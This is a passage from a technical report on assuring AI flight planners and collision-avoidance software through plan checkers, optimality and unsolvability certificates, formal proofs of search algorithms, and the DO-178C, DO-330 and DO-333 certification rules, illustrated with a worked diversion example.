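The method also checks whether the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, which is different from checking whether a decision is correct. Stability is the right requirement for a picture of a pedestrian, but a diversion planner should change its answer when the wind drops from 45 to 40 knots, and a collision avoidance network should switch from a descent to a climb at some point. A tester would have to exclude the inputs near such boundaries or supply the correct answer on each side. This sampling is more useful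 for modest claims far from the boundaries. With a margin of one in a thousand, the same formula requires 2.3 million inputs, which a computer can run in an afternoon.

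## Checking each plan with an independent program

Developers use tests and simulations to try to show that a planner gives right answers across the situations it could meet. An easier option is to accept that the planner may sometimes be wrong and have a separate, simpler program check each answer and reject the wrong ones. The developers then have to establish that every answer the checker accepts is correct. Because this claim concerns only the checker, they can make the planner as complicated as they like and change it without redoing the argument.

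Dold, Helmert and colleagues explain in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) that a checker can test whether a plan is correct from the plan alone, but needs a certificate from the planner to check that a plan is optimal or that no plan exists.

### Checking that a plan obeys the rules

A plan checker works through the plan one action at a time within the planning model. For the route through Q to C, with 40 minutes of fuel, it does the following:

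| Step | What the plan checker tests | Time used (min) | Fuel left (min) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan starts at the aircraft's position | 0 | 40 | Pass |
| 2 | The leg from the start to Q is on the map and avoids closed airspace | 14 | 26 | Pass |
| 3 | The leg from Q to C is on the map and avoids closed airspace | 30 | 10 | Pass |
| 4 | C has at least 1,800 metres of runway | 30 | 10 | Pass |
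| 5 | The total matches the 30 minutes the planner claimed | 30 | 10 | Accept |

If a faulty planner had returned the 26-minute route through P to B, the checker would have rejected it at the second leg, which crosses the closed block.

The search generated seven partial routes, estimated the time remaining on each and kept them in order. The checker examined two legs and made no choices. The difference is greater on larger maps. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner typically examines about 20,000 connections in one search, but a checker would need only 15 steps for a route with 15 legs. The checker also has no list of partial routes and no stopping rule, so it cannot have faults in either. It needs its own code for calculating how long a leg takes in a given wind. If it uses the planner's code, a mistake in that code will affect both programs and the checker will not detect it.

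Checking is harder in temporal planning, where actions last for some time and can overlap. Suppose a plan has the crew dump fuel for 12 minutes while the aircraft descends, and a rule forbids dumping below a certain altitude. The checker has to put every start and end in order, work out the situation after each one, and confirm that any condition required throughout an action holds in every interval of that action. The definition of a valid plan also has to specify how to treat events at the same instant, such as one action switching off a pump just as another starts to need it.

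In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note that plans in PDDL, a widely used planning language, are hard to check by eye because the language's rules are complex. Programs such as VAL and INVAL routinely check these plans, but the programs could contain mistakes too. Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore proved a plan checker correct in 2018 for classical planning, where actions have no duration, and Abdulaziz and Koller did the same for temporal planning in 2022. Each proof shows that the checker's verdicts agree with a formal-logic definition of a valid plan.

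### Certifying that no better plan exists

To show that 30 minutes is the best possible time, the planner can attach a number π(v) to each point v on the map. The numbers must satisfy one condition on every permitted leg from a point u to a point v:

π(v) ≤ π(u) + cost(u, v)

Now take any route from the start to the goal and add up this condition over its legs. The numbers at the points in between cancel, which leaves

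cost of the route ≥ π(goal) − π(start)

If a plan costs exactly π(goal) − π(start), no route is cheaper. The argument covers every route without listing any of them.

The diversion has two possible destinations, so it helps to add a final point called "landed", which the aircraft reaches from B or C at no cost. The planner supplies these numbers: start 0, P 13, Q 14, R 19, B 34, C 30 and landed 30. The checker then tests every leg:

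| Leg from u to v | Cost (min) | π(v) | π(u) + cost | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to P | 13 | 13 | 13 | Yes |
| Start to Q | 14 | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| Start to R | 19 | 19 | 19 | Yes |
| P to R | 10 | 19 | 23 | Yes |
| Q to C | 16 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Q to R | 39 | 19 | 53 | Yes |
| R to B | 15 | 34 | 34 | Yes |
| B to landed | 0 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| C to landed | 0 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

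All nine comparisons hold and π(landed) − π(start) is 30, so the route to C is optimal. The checker must compute which legs the model permits without relying on the planner. If it used the planner's list and that list omitted the leg from R to B, it could accept a wrong answer.

This check catches the planner with the faulty stopping rule, which returns C at 35 minutes when the arrival procedure there adds five. To certify that answer, the planner would need π(start) = 0 and π(landed) = 35. But π(R) can be at most 19, so π(B) can be at most 34, and so can π(landed). Any certificate for 35 minutes therefore breaks the condition on at least one leg, and the checker rejects it.

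The numbers do not have to be exact travel times. Any value from 15 to 19 at R would have worked, with B adjusted to match. The numbers are also useful when the plan is not the best one. If a planner returns the 38-minute route through P and R to B, the table above proves that it is at most eight minutes longer than the best route. An operator could set a rule that accepts any plan within, for example, two minutes of the bound, which would suit planners that do not guarantee the best plan.

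The certificate contains one number per point, and checking it takes one comparison per leg. For the Emergency Landing Planner's network of 1,000 points and 100,000 legs, the certificate would take up about 8 kilobytes, and a computer could check it in well under a second. This size is only right if the best route depends on nothing but the aircraft's location. If it also depends on 30 on-off facts, such as which systems the crew has restarted, each combination of location and facts is a separate state with its own number. The certificate would then cover about a trillion states and fill more than 8 terabytes.

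### Certifying that no plan exists

With only 28 minutes of fuel, the planner reports that it can find no route. A state now consists of a location and the fuel left, and the certificate is a set of states with three properties:

1. The set contains the starting state.
2. Every permitted action from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.
3. No state in the set is a goal.

The set contains no goal, and the aircraft starts inside it and cannot leave, so it can never reach a goal. For the diversion, five states are enough: the start with 28 minutes of fuel, P with 15, Q with 14, R with 9, and R with 5 for an aircraft that came through P. The three legs from the start lead to the next three states in this list. From P, the aircraft can only fly on to R, arriving with 5 minutes left, because the leg to B is closed. At Q, it has 14 minutes of fuel and needs 16 to reach C. At R, it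 has at most 9 and needs 15 to reach B. None of the five states is a landing at B or C, so the checker accepts the claim.

If a faulty planner never considered R and left it out of the set, the checker would find that the leg from the start to R leads outside the set and reject the certificate. If the aircraft had 32 minutes of fuel and the planner still reported no route, no valid certificate could exist, because any set with the first two properties would include an arrival at C with two minutes to spare.

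The set may contain states that the aircraft can never be in, as long as the three properties hold. This allows shorter descriptions, such as "at most 28 minutes of fuel at the start, 15 at P, 14 at Q and 9 at R". Wang and Abdulaziz use a test problem in which somebody has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. The problem has no solution if twice the number of matches is less than the number of fuses, and this inequality replaces a very long list of states.

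### Certificates for large planning problems

Wang and Abdulaziz explain, however, that in the worst case certificates of both kinds grow exponentially with the size of the problem, unless two classes of computing problems, NP and PSPACE, are the same. Most computer scientists think this is unlikely.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert's *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017) introduced certificates that can stay short for large classes of classical problems. Dold and colleagues describe two methods for certifying optimality, which Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson proposed in 2023. The first reduces proving optimality to proving unsolvability, but increases the number of facts and actions exponentially. The second avoids this increase but suits only certain kinds of search.

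Dold and colleagues propose a single form of certificate for both optimality and unsolvability. It describes a set of pairs, each containing a state and the cost of reaching it. In the diversion, the set would contain every pair in which the aircraft is at a point v and has flown for at least π(v) minutes. The certificate must prove that the set contains the starting state at cost zero, that no action leads out of the set, and that no pair in it has a goal state with a cost below the claimed minimum.

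The proof consists of inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. For instance, 16a + 8b + 4c + 2d + e ≥ 30 means that the flying time so far, written in binary digits, is at least 30 minutes. Each new inequality must follow from earlier ones by a few simple rules, such as adding two inequalities, or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. For example, dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 1 by 2 gives x + y ≥ 1/2, and the 1/2 can be rounded up to 1 because x and y are whole numbers. VeriPB, an existing proof checker, can verify such a proof without any information about planning. A separate plan checker confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost, so the verifier does not have to rely on the cost reported by the planner.

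A* can write this proof while it searches. It records each state it has extended and the cost of reaching it. For states still on the list at the end, it must also prove that the estimate of the remaining cost is not too high. In the diversion, the planner used an estimate of 15 minutes for the leg from R to B without working it out, so the proof would have to show that 15 minutes is not too high. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for two families of estimates. If a programming mistake makes an estimate too high, the planner may return a slow route, but the verifier will reject the invalid proof.

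Dold and colleagues calculate that writing the proof slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided the same is true of computing the estimates. This result describes how the work grows, but gives no figures in seconds or megabytes. It also means that the certificate can be about as long as the search. A search that extends a million states writes at least a million inequalities. At 200 bytes each, these would take up 200 megabytes, a large share of the 512 megabytes in a recent flight management computer. The verifier may therefore have nearly as much to process as the planner did, so its advantage is simplicity more than speed. Dold and colleagues conjecture that the method will work for many other kinds of planner.

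### Results for temporal planning

Temporal planners are intricate programs, and changing one so that it produces short certificates would mean altering its algorithms. Wang and Abdulaziz leave the planner out and translate the question into a form for which certificates already exist:

1. A program called a grounder replaces templates such as "fly from x to y" with specific actions such as "fly from the start to Q".
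2. A formally verified translator turns the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with a finite number of positions and some clocks.
3. TChecker, a fast but unverified program, searches for a run of these machines that reaches the goal. If no run exists, it produces a certificate.
4. A formally verified checker, written by Wimmer and von Mutius, examines the certificate.

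The proof about the translator only has to show that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the machines, so if there is no run, there is no valid plan. The machines might also have runs that correspond to no plan. These could stop the system from certifying a true claim, but they could not make it certify a false one.

The system and five uncertified alternatives each tried 397 instances, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory per run:

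| Method | Proved unsolvable | Out of time | Out of memory | Crash or no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Abdulaziz (certified) | 75 | 176 | 135 | 11 |
| nuXmv | 146 | 251 | 0 | 0 |
| TAMER, first variant | 112 | 154 | 131 | 0 |
| OPTIC | 106 | 197 | 94 | 0 |
| UPPAAL | 66 | 330 | 0 | 1 |
| TAMER, second variant | 2 | 305 | 90 | 0 |

The certified system proved more instances than UPPAAL and about half as many as the best tool, so certification did not make it hopelessly slow. A larger problem is that every method failed on most instances. Results also varied greatly by type of problem, and 68 of the 75 certified proofs came from one type, in which robots carry pallets until their batteries run down. In a harder version, where the batteries last longer relative to the charge needed to move, the certified system proved none of the 128 instances. This is discouraging for diversion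 planning, because fuel limits an aircraft much as a battery limits these robots. OPTIC settled 101 instances from these two groups with a simple check that no robot had enough charge to move, but that check would not settle the case of an aircraft with 28 minutes of fuel, which can still reach many places.

When the system reaches no verdict, it gives no wrong answer, but it leaves the question open. That is tolerable in a laboratory, but a flight crew whose planner's answer has just been rejected has neither a diversion nor a proof that none exists, so the design must include a fallback. The experiment's limits of 30 minutes and almost a hundred times the memory of that flight management computer also suggest that proofs of this kind should be done on the ground for now.

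In *Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, a shorter account written before the system could run, Wang and Abdulaziz call the design a compromise between trustworthiness, performance and ease of implementation. Users still have to trust several parts, including the compiler, the grounder and the program that reads the PDDL file. The grounder is the most worrying, because if it left out "fly from R to B", the rest of the system could correctly certify that the reduced problem has no solution even though the aircraft could reach B. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) is a step towards removing this weakness.

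The definitions, program and proofs run to 43,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof mechanically. AI models wrote more than 99 percent of the 15,800 lines that extend the system to quantities such as battery charge. Isabelle checks the proofs in the same way whoever wrote them, but the definitions need closer human attention. If the formal definition of a valid plan excluded some plans that the real rules allow, the theorem would still be true, but the crew could see "no plan exists" when the real rules allow one.

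For models closer to a real aircraft, a certificate may be impossible to produce. Fuel flow changes continuously with weight, altitude and speed, while runways open and close at particular moments. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that planning problems that mix continuous and sudden change are undecidable in general, meaning that no program can settle every case. It adds that a certificate of unsolvability does not help a person understand why there is no plan. In the small diversion example, a program could tell the pilot that C is two minutes out of reach, but a proof with a million inequalities provides no such summary.

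### What the planning model leaves out

A checker compares the plan with the planning model but does not check whether the model matches the world. The route to C is about 150 miles long and takes 30 minutes with a 60-knot tailwind. If the wind has since changed to a 20-knot headwind, the flight takes 41 minutes, but the aircraft has fuel for only 40. The plan checker still accepts the route, and the certificate still proves that the route is the best one in the model.

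A checker can reduce this risk by taking its weather and runway data from a different source than the planner does, or by testing the plan against less favourable conditions. For example, it could require the route to stay within the fuel limit with 40 knots less tailwind. Such a test takes one extra pass through the plan, but it protects only against errors that somebody thought to allow for.

The model can also be wrong about the aircraft's own equipment. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a factory, where a process has to stay switched on while a machine does two jobs of 20 time units each. The planning model contains only this requirement, but the machine, which the paper calls the platform, has two further limits. After each job, a component is hot and needs either 10 units of rest or 2 units of active cooling, and the whole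 process must finish within 50 units.

One plan runs the first job from time 1 to 21 and the second from 22 to 42. It is valid in the planning model, but the machine cannot start the second job at 22 because the component is still hot. Another plan waits and runs the second job from 32 to 52. The machine accepts every command, but the process passes its deadline and can enter an unsafe state. A plan checker that used only the planning model would accept both plans. A third plan, which inserts the cooling step between the jobs, is executable and safe. Aircraft have similar limits: a starter motor may need to cool between attempts to restart an engine, and a planner that did not model this could order a second attempt too soon.

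Panjkovic and colleagues add a model of the platform and look for a plan that works however the platform behaves within that model. In their better method, an ordinary planner generates a plan, which is then checked against the platform model. If the plan fails, the method finds the shortest opening sequence of actions that would fail whatever the timing, and prevents the planner from using it again. The benchmarks required between one and eight rounds of this process. The method solved 130 instances within four hours each, compared with 87 for a method that handles both models in a single formula.

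The check covers only a limited number of platform events for each event in the plan. The better method solved 63 instances with a limit of two and 13 with a limit of five. Raising the limit may expose unsafe sequences that a lower one would miss, but it may also leave the tool without an answer. Someone also has to write the platform model, so it can leave things out too.

### When a ground checker needs tool qualification

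A checker that runs in the aircraft is airborne software, so DO-178C applies to it. Developers can also use the same checker on the ground as a test oracle, for instance to judge the 300,000 simulated diversions that would support a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per diversion. The checker is then a tool, and DO-330 describes how to qualify it, or show that it is dependable enough for that use.

A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. If engineers review every verdict themselves, the checker needs no qualification, but nobody will review 300,000 of them. The strictness depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the airborne software. DO-178C sets five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

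| What the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The last row applies to a checker that only judges test results. For TQL-5, the developer states what the tool has to do in the project and shows by testing that it does so, but doesn't have to document how the tool was developed. If the developer also argues that the checker makes some reviews of the planner's code unnecessary, the second row applies, and for software at levels A and B the developer must also provide evidence about the tool's own requirements and development.

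These tests should be mostly wrong answers, because a checker that accepted everything would pass any test made up only of correct ones. For the diversion planner, they would include a route that clips the edge of the closed block, a runway one metre too short, a plan that needs one minute more fuel than the aircraft has, and a certificate with one number too high by one.

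## Proofs about the search program itself

A plan checker can reject a wrong plan only after the planner has produced it, when the crew may already need an answer. A proof about the planner can rule out wrong plans before the first flight, because it covers every input in a stated range. Engineers would like to prove four properties:

- soundness: every plan the program returns obeys the planning model and reaches the goal
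- completeness: if a plan exists, the program returns one
- optimality: no plan is cheaper than the one the program returns
- termination: the program always stops, and in an aircraft it must stop within a stated time

A planner needs all four properties. A program that always answers "no route" is sound and stops at once, but it is not complete. One that takes a week to find the best route is sound, complete and optimal, but too slow for an aircraft with 40 minutes of fuel.

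### Why best-first search returns the fastest route

The usual way to prove something about a loop is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. It is therefore true after any number of passes.

The diversion planner's soundness follows from the invariant that every partial route on the list starts at the aircraft's position, uses only permitted legs and stays within the fuel limit. The invariant holds at the start, when the list contains only the empty route. Each pass adds a route only after checking its new leg, so the invariant continues to hold. The program returns only complete routes from the list, so every route it returns obeys the rules. This argument does not depend on the estimate h, so a bad estimate can make the route slow but cannot make it break the rules.

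Proving optimality requires a second invariant. If any route exists, the list contains the opening part of a fastest route until the program returns an answer. This is true at the start, because every route begins with the empty one. A pass could make it false only by extending that opening part or discarding it. If the program extends it, one of the new partial routes is a longer opening part of the same fastest route. The program cannot discard it for breaking the fuel, runway or airspace rules, because the fastest route obeys them all. The program can discard it as a duplicate only if another partial route reaches the same point at least as quickly, and then some fastest route begins with that one instead. If the program has already extended the other route, the same argument applies to its extensions.

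Suppose a complete route that takes c minutes reaches the top of the list, and the fastest possible time is C*. The opening part of a fastest route on the list has f = g + h ≤ C*, because h is never more than the actual time remaining. The complete route is at the top, so c ≤ f ≤ C*. No route takes less than C*, so c = C*.

The search also has to end. If every leg takes at least a minute, a route within 40 minutes of fuel has at most 40 legs, and a finite map has finitely many such routes. If the list runs out before the program finds a complete route, no route exists, because otherwise the list would still contain the opening part of one. This proves completeness, meaning that the program finds a route whenever one exists.

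This proof fails at the step c ≤ f for the planner with the faulty stopping rule, because that planner can return a route that is not at the top of the list. The proof cannot be completed until the fault is fixed, even if tests have missed it.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and a program can break any of them:

- The estimate must never be too high. Suppose a programmer adds two minutes to h for the approach but not to the cost of the legs. With the slow arrival at C, the partial route to R then has f = 19 + 17 = 36, so the planner returns C at 35 minutes and misses B at 34.
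- Reaching a point sooner must be at least as good in every respect. If a faster leg burns more fuel, the duplicate rule could discard the only route with enough fuel to land. Coles, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *On-board Planning for Robotic Space Missions using Temporal PDDL*, describe a planner that has to keep such duplicates, because the timing constraints depend on how it reached each state.
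- The list must fit in memory. A program that drops entries when the list is full may drop the opening part of the fastest route.
- The arithmetic must be exact, or the proof must allow for rounding.

This proof is about the method, and the code may still differ from it. A machine-checked proof about an executable program removes much of that risk. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2023) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a program that turns a planning problem into a logical formula, which another program then tries to satisfy. Testing a leading planner of the same kind against the verified program showed that the planner sometimes falsely reported that no plan of a certain length existed. A developer could test an aircraft's planner this way on the ground, even if the verified program were too slow to use in flight.

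### No-fly zones in an Airbus planner

In KIEZ 4-0, a German research project led by Airbus Defence and Space, engineers applied proof to one part of an Airbus planner that chooses routes for an unmanned aircraft. The planner uses a temporal plan network, a graph of alternative activities with limits on their timing. Each route has to avoid no-fly zones, some of which change over time. *Formal Verification for Safe AI-based Flight Planning for UAVs* (Bouchekir, Guzman Cancimance et al., 2023) calls a plan safe if the next planned action does not violate constraints such as these.

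For the low-level requirements, which are close to the code, Bouchekir and colleagues used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver takes a formula that combines logic with arithmetic and looks for values that make it true. The engineer uses it to search for an input on which the code would break a requirement. If the solver finds one, the engineer has a failing test case. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for all inputs in the range. For the design requirements, they used PVS, a proof assistant like Isabelle/HOL.

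A solver can find faults that tests can miss. Suppose the code calculates the aircraft's position once a minute along a leg and checks whether each position is inside a closed zone. At 240 knots, the aircraft flies four miles between positions. A zone from mile 5 to mile 7 falls between the positions at miles 4 and 8, so the code accepts a leg that crosses it. Tests with larger zones would all pass, but the solver would return the small zone as a counterexample.

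The research institute fortiss reports that its experts verified the main algorithms that check for violations of static and dynamic no-fly zones, and that this work identified design errors and potential violations in the code. Its press release doesn't give the number of errors or the effort involved, so it can't be used to compare proof with testing. On its project page, *Case study KIEZ4-0*, fortiss makes the broader claim that the team demonstrated the safety and reliability of AI in flight control and assistance systems. Proofs about the zone checks support only the narrower claim that the planner's routes stay out of no-fly zones. They could hold even if the planner overlooked a good route or found none.

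### DAIDALUS and the meaning of "well clear"

NASA's DAIDALUS software helps the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft stay "well clear" of other traffic. In the default settings that Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues describe in *DAIDALUS*, two aircraft violate this separation if they are within 450 feet vertically and meet either of two horizontal conditions: they are already within 4,000 feet of each other, or they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet and a measure of the time left is 35 seconds or less.

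DAIDALUS searches through possible manoeuvres. For turns, it checks possible directions of flight in one-degree steps. For each direction, it projects the aircraft's path through the turn and then straight ahead, and projects the other aircraft's path in a straight line. It marks the direction as a conflict if the two aircraft would lose separation within a set time. It does the same for speeds and climb rates, and displays the conflicts to the pilot as bands.

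Muñoz and colleagues proved in PVS that, for each step, the software marks a conflict exactly when the manoeuvre would cause a loss of separation within that time. It therefore never shows a dangerous direction as free (soundness) or a free one as dangerous (completeness). The theorem assumes that the other aircraft holds its course and speed, and that the position and velocity data are correct. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, later added a way to deal with sensor errors.

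The proofs also exposed faults in the specification before anyone built them into the software. NASA's formal methods group had listed properties that any sensible definition of "well clear" should have. One was symmetry, meaning that both aircraft get the same result. Another was that two aircraft flying straight should have at most one continuous period of violation, so that an alert does not disappear and then come back (NASA slides, 2024). According to NASA, checking these properties in PVS helped eliminate two of the three proposed definitions.

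The proofs are about a model written in PVS, but the aircraft would run code in Java or C++. To check that the code matches the model, the team ran both on the same 95 difficult encounters, each with about 180 time steps, in two configurations. They compared 400 random points in each band and counted a step as a disagreement if more than 1 percent of the points differed. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the steps disagreed, which allows for up to 34 disagreements. The results strongly suggest that the code follows the model, but they don't prove it, because the comparison covered only a sample of encounters and points.

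In the published description, the procedure for turns moves on to the next direction only when it finds a conflict. If the first ten degrees of a turn were free and the next direction was not, the procedure would place the conflict band about ten degrees too early. This is probably a slip in the printed version, since the theorem would be false for such a procedure, but the proof would not cover a program that an engineer wrote from the paper.

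Muñoz and colleagues give no figure for the effort. NASA slides from about the same time list the proofs of the algorithms as done, the prototype code as mostly done, and the software verification as still in progress. According to NASA, DAIDALUS has since become the reference implementation for DO-365, the US performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems.

### A verified optimisation solver

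Some guidance software sets continuous quantities, such as engine thrust, instead of choosing among separate routes. At each time step, it looks for the lowest-cost sequence of commands for the next few seconds that obeys every constraint. If the problem is convex, a solution that is better than all its neighbours is also the best overall, which makes the search much easier. *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* (Cohen, Feron and Garoche, 2020) notes that reusable rockets already use such algorithms to land, but that the software lacks the level of qualification that civil aircraft require.

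They verified a solver based on the ellipsoid method. The search starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain every permissible solution. Each pass works as follows:

1. The solver examines the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. If the centre breaks a constraint, the solver cuts away the half in which that constraint stays broken. Otherwise, it records the centre if it is the best so far and cuts away the half in which the cost is higher.
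3. It encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

The invariant is that no solution outside the ellipsoid is better than the best one found so far. Solutions whose cost is within ε of the minimum fill a region of at least a known size. Once the ellipsoid is smaller than that region, part of the region lies outside it, so the best solution found is also within ε of the minimum. This happens after at most

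N = 2n(n + 1) × ln(RV / rε)

passes. In this formula, n is the number of variables, R is the radius of a ball that contains all permissible solutions, r is the radius of a ball that fits inside them, and V is the largest possible difference in cost.

Cohen and colleagues wrote a generator that produces the solver in C, with a contract for each function stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. They set out to verify that the program always returns a permissible solution within ε of the best, in a fixed number of passes. The tool Frama-C turned the contracts into logical formulas, and an SMT solver proved them. They do not report how long the work took, but they had to write libraries defining vectors, matrices, ellipsoids and optimality before the tools could prove anything about them.

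The example is a laboratory helicopter that has to land without hitting the ground on the way. With 16 variables, R = 322, r = 8.06, V = 162 and ε = 0.25, the formula gives 5,528 passes.

Rounding errors required two changes. In the worst case, the ellipsoid becomes longer and thinner and the numbers grow exponentially, so Cohen and colleagues added a step that corrects its shape. They also widened the ellipsoid by about 0.07 percent at each pass so that rounding could not push the best solution outside it. They calculated that this raises the number of passes to 6,817.

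That number appears to be too low. Widening a circle by a factor λ multiplies its area by λ², and widening an ellipsoid in n dimensions multiplies its volume by λⁿ. The derivation uses λ^(n/2) instead. With the correct exponent, the bound is about 8,890 passes. Because of this mistake in the proof on paper, a program that stopped after 6,817 passes would not have the guarantee its designers intended.

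The proof also assumes that the helicopter starts within a stated range of conditions. It covers the solver but not other requirements, such as how well the controller flies the helicopter. Cohen and colleagues chose the ellipsoid method because it is easier to prove correct, although it is slower than commonly used methods.

### How long a search may run

Flight software shares a computer with other programs, and each has a fixed amount of time to finish. The developer therefore needs an upper bound on the worst-case execution time on the actual hardware. In the helicopter example, the bound would be the maximum number of passes multiplied by the longest time one pass can take. Cohen and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds per solution on a 3.1-gigahertz desktop processor, and their controller works in half-second steps. A flight computer a third as fast would need about 0.6 seconds, which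 is longer than a step. The measured time also isn't an upper bound, because another run may take longer.

A planner's worst-case search time depends on what counts as a state. If only location mattered, and the estimate of the remaining cost never fell by more than the cost of the leg just flown, best-first search would extend each point at most once. The search would then take at most five seconds on the Emergency Landing Planner's network of 100,000 connections, at 50 microseconds per connection. But each additional on-off fact that matters can double the number of states, so ten such facts could raise the worst case to 85 minutes, and twenty to about two months.

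Planning research has mostly worked with far more computing time and memory. Coles and colleagues point out that competitions give a planner 30 minutes on a modern processor and several gigabytes of memory, at least ten times what space hardware offers. Their planner saves memory by reconstructing some information from the plan when needed instead of storing it with every state, but this adds work to each step.

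A simple way to get a bound is to limit how many partial routes the program may extend. This limit is better than one on clock time because it ensures that the same input always gives the same answer. In the original diversion, a limit of two would stop the search after it had extended the start and P. The list would hold Q with f = 30 and R with f = 34, but no complete route. The program must then report that it ran out of steps, because "no route exists" would be false.

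An anytime planner reduces this problem by finding a route quickly and improving it while time remains. It can begin by multiplying h by 1.5, which usually helps it find a complete route sooner. The optimality argument then gives g + 1.5h ≤ 1.5 × (g + h) ≤ 1.5 × C*, so the first route takes at most 50 percent longer than the fastest one. The planner stores that route and replaces it only when it has found a better complete route.

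Like a certificate, the list also gives a bound on how much better another route could be. When the search above stopped, the lowest f on the list was 30, so no route takes less than 30 minutes.

| Property | Search runs to the end | Search stops at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Holds | Holds for any plan the program returns |
| Completeness | Holds | Lost: a plan may exist that the program has not found |
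| Optimality | Holds | Replaced by a limit on how much better another plan could be |
| Bounded time | Often no practical bound | Holds, if each step has a bound |

An aircraft needs a default to follow until its anytime planner finds a first plan. The rover that Coles and colleagues describe defaults to its current plan, which it pauses when a new goal appears and resumes if it fails to make a new one. An aircraft cannot pause, and after an engine failure it may no longer be able to fly the old plan.

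### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer claim credit for a proof without having to defend it as an alternative to the standard. Cook (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz Europäisch Zertifizieren unter Industrie 4.0 Aspekten für Flugsteuerung*, Airbus's final report on KIEZ 4-0, warns that departures from the established standards are hard to justify and put a project at high risk.

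A proof can replace some tests, as well as reviews of requirements, design and source code. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, in 2002 Airbus used a tool called Caveat to prove low-level requirements for the A380 instead of running unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The magazine adds that claims about the executable object code, the machine instructions that the aircraft runs, need more justification. A proof about source code does not cover errors that the compiler introduces, so the developer must also show that the proved properties still hold in the compiled code.

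If proof replaces tests, the developer can no longer use the structural coverage of those tests as a check. Under DO-333, the developer has to show instead that the proof covers each requirement completely, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts. For a planner, complete requirements would have to specify what it does when it reaches its step limit, as well as when it finds a route.

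Tests on the target computer remain necessary because they can reveal problems that a proof about the code usually leaves out, such as an interrupt at the wrong moment, sensor data in an unexpected format or a processor that takes longer than expected. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an unofficial paper from a user group of the standards bodies, explains that using proof leaves the objectives for object code unchanged but adds an objective, FM-10, to the checks on the verification itself.

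The developer must also justify the method and the tool. The notation needs a precise mathematical meaning, the method must never report a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must state and defend every assumption. Like a plan checker on the ground, the tool may need qualification under DO-330. Formal tools had rarely gone through this process when NASA commissioned studies of it in 2014. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* and *DO 330 case studies RC* describe simulated qualifications of three tools, Java PathFinder, CodeHawk and Kind 2. These simulations give applicants a model to follow, but they did not have to satisfy a regulator.

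### The objection that the specification may be wrong

Critics of formal verification object that a proof is only as good as its specification. Suppose engineers prove that a planner never returns a route through airspace that is closed at the time of planning. If a zone on the route closes ten minutes later, the planner can send the aircraft into it without violating the theorem.

Aviation rules are especially hard to turn into formal requirements because they were written for pilots who would use judgement. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses work by Webster and others, who used model checking, an automatic search through all the states of a model, to examine whether an unmanned aircraft's control system follows the Rules of the Air. Some passages in those rules can be interpreted in more than one way, so engineers have to choose an interpretation before they can prove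 anything. A proof cannot show that a regulator or another pilot would expect that interpretation.

Defenders of proof can reply that tests have the same weakness, because a tester working from the same requirement would never count the late closure as a failure. To write a requirement formally, someone must at least settle what it means. Engineers can then examine its consequences, as NASA did when it rejected two definitions of "well clear".

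The reply holds for tests that only compare outputs with written requirements, but a pilot who watches a simulated flight can object to something that no requirement mentions, such as a legal route that leads into a thunderstorm. A proof assistant cannot detect such a problem, so proofs about a planner do not remove the need for realistic simulations with pilots.

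## Proofs and complete comparisons for decision tables and neural networks

Researchers have proved more about collision avoidance than about any other aircraft decision function. Collision avoidance is easier to verify by proof than diversion planning because the system chooses from a short list of advisories and a few numbers describe each situation. Failure also has an agreed definition, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. But a direct proof about the ACAS X tables is infeasible because it would have to consider half a trillion cases or more, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

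### Where an advisory is certain to work

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the geometry of an encounter, rather than the table, to work out a safe region for each advisory. This region contains the intruder positions for which obeying the advisory is certain to prevent a near collision. The paper then checks whether the table issues each advisory only inside its safe region.

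Take an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. If v is the present vertical speed, V the ordered speed and a the acceleration, the slowest climb that obeys the order gains this much height in t seconds:

- vt + at²/2, until the aircraft reaches the speed V
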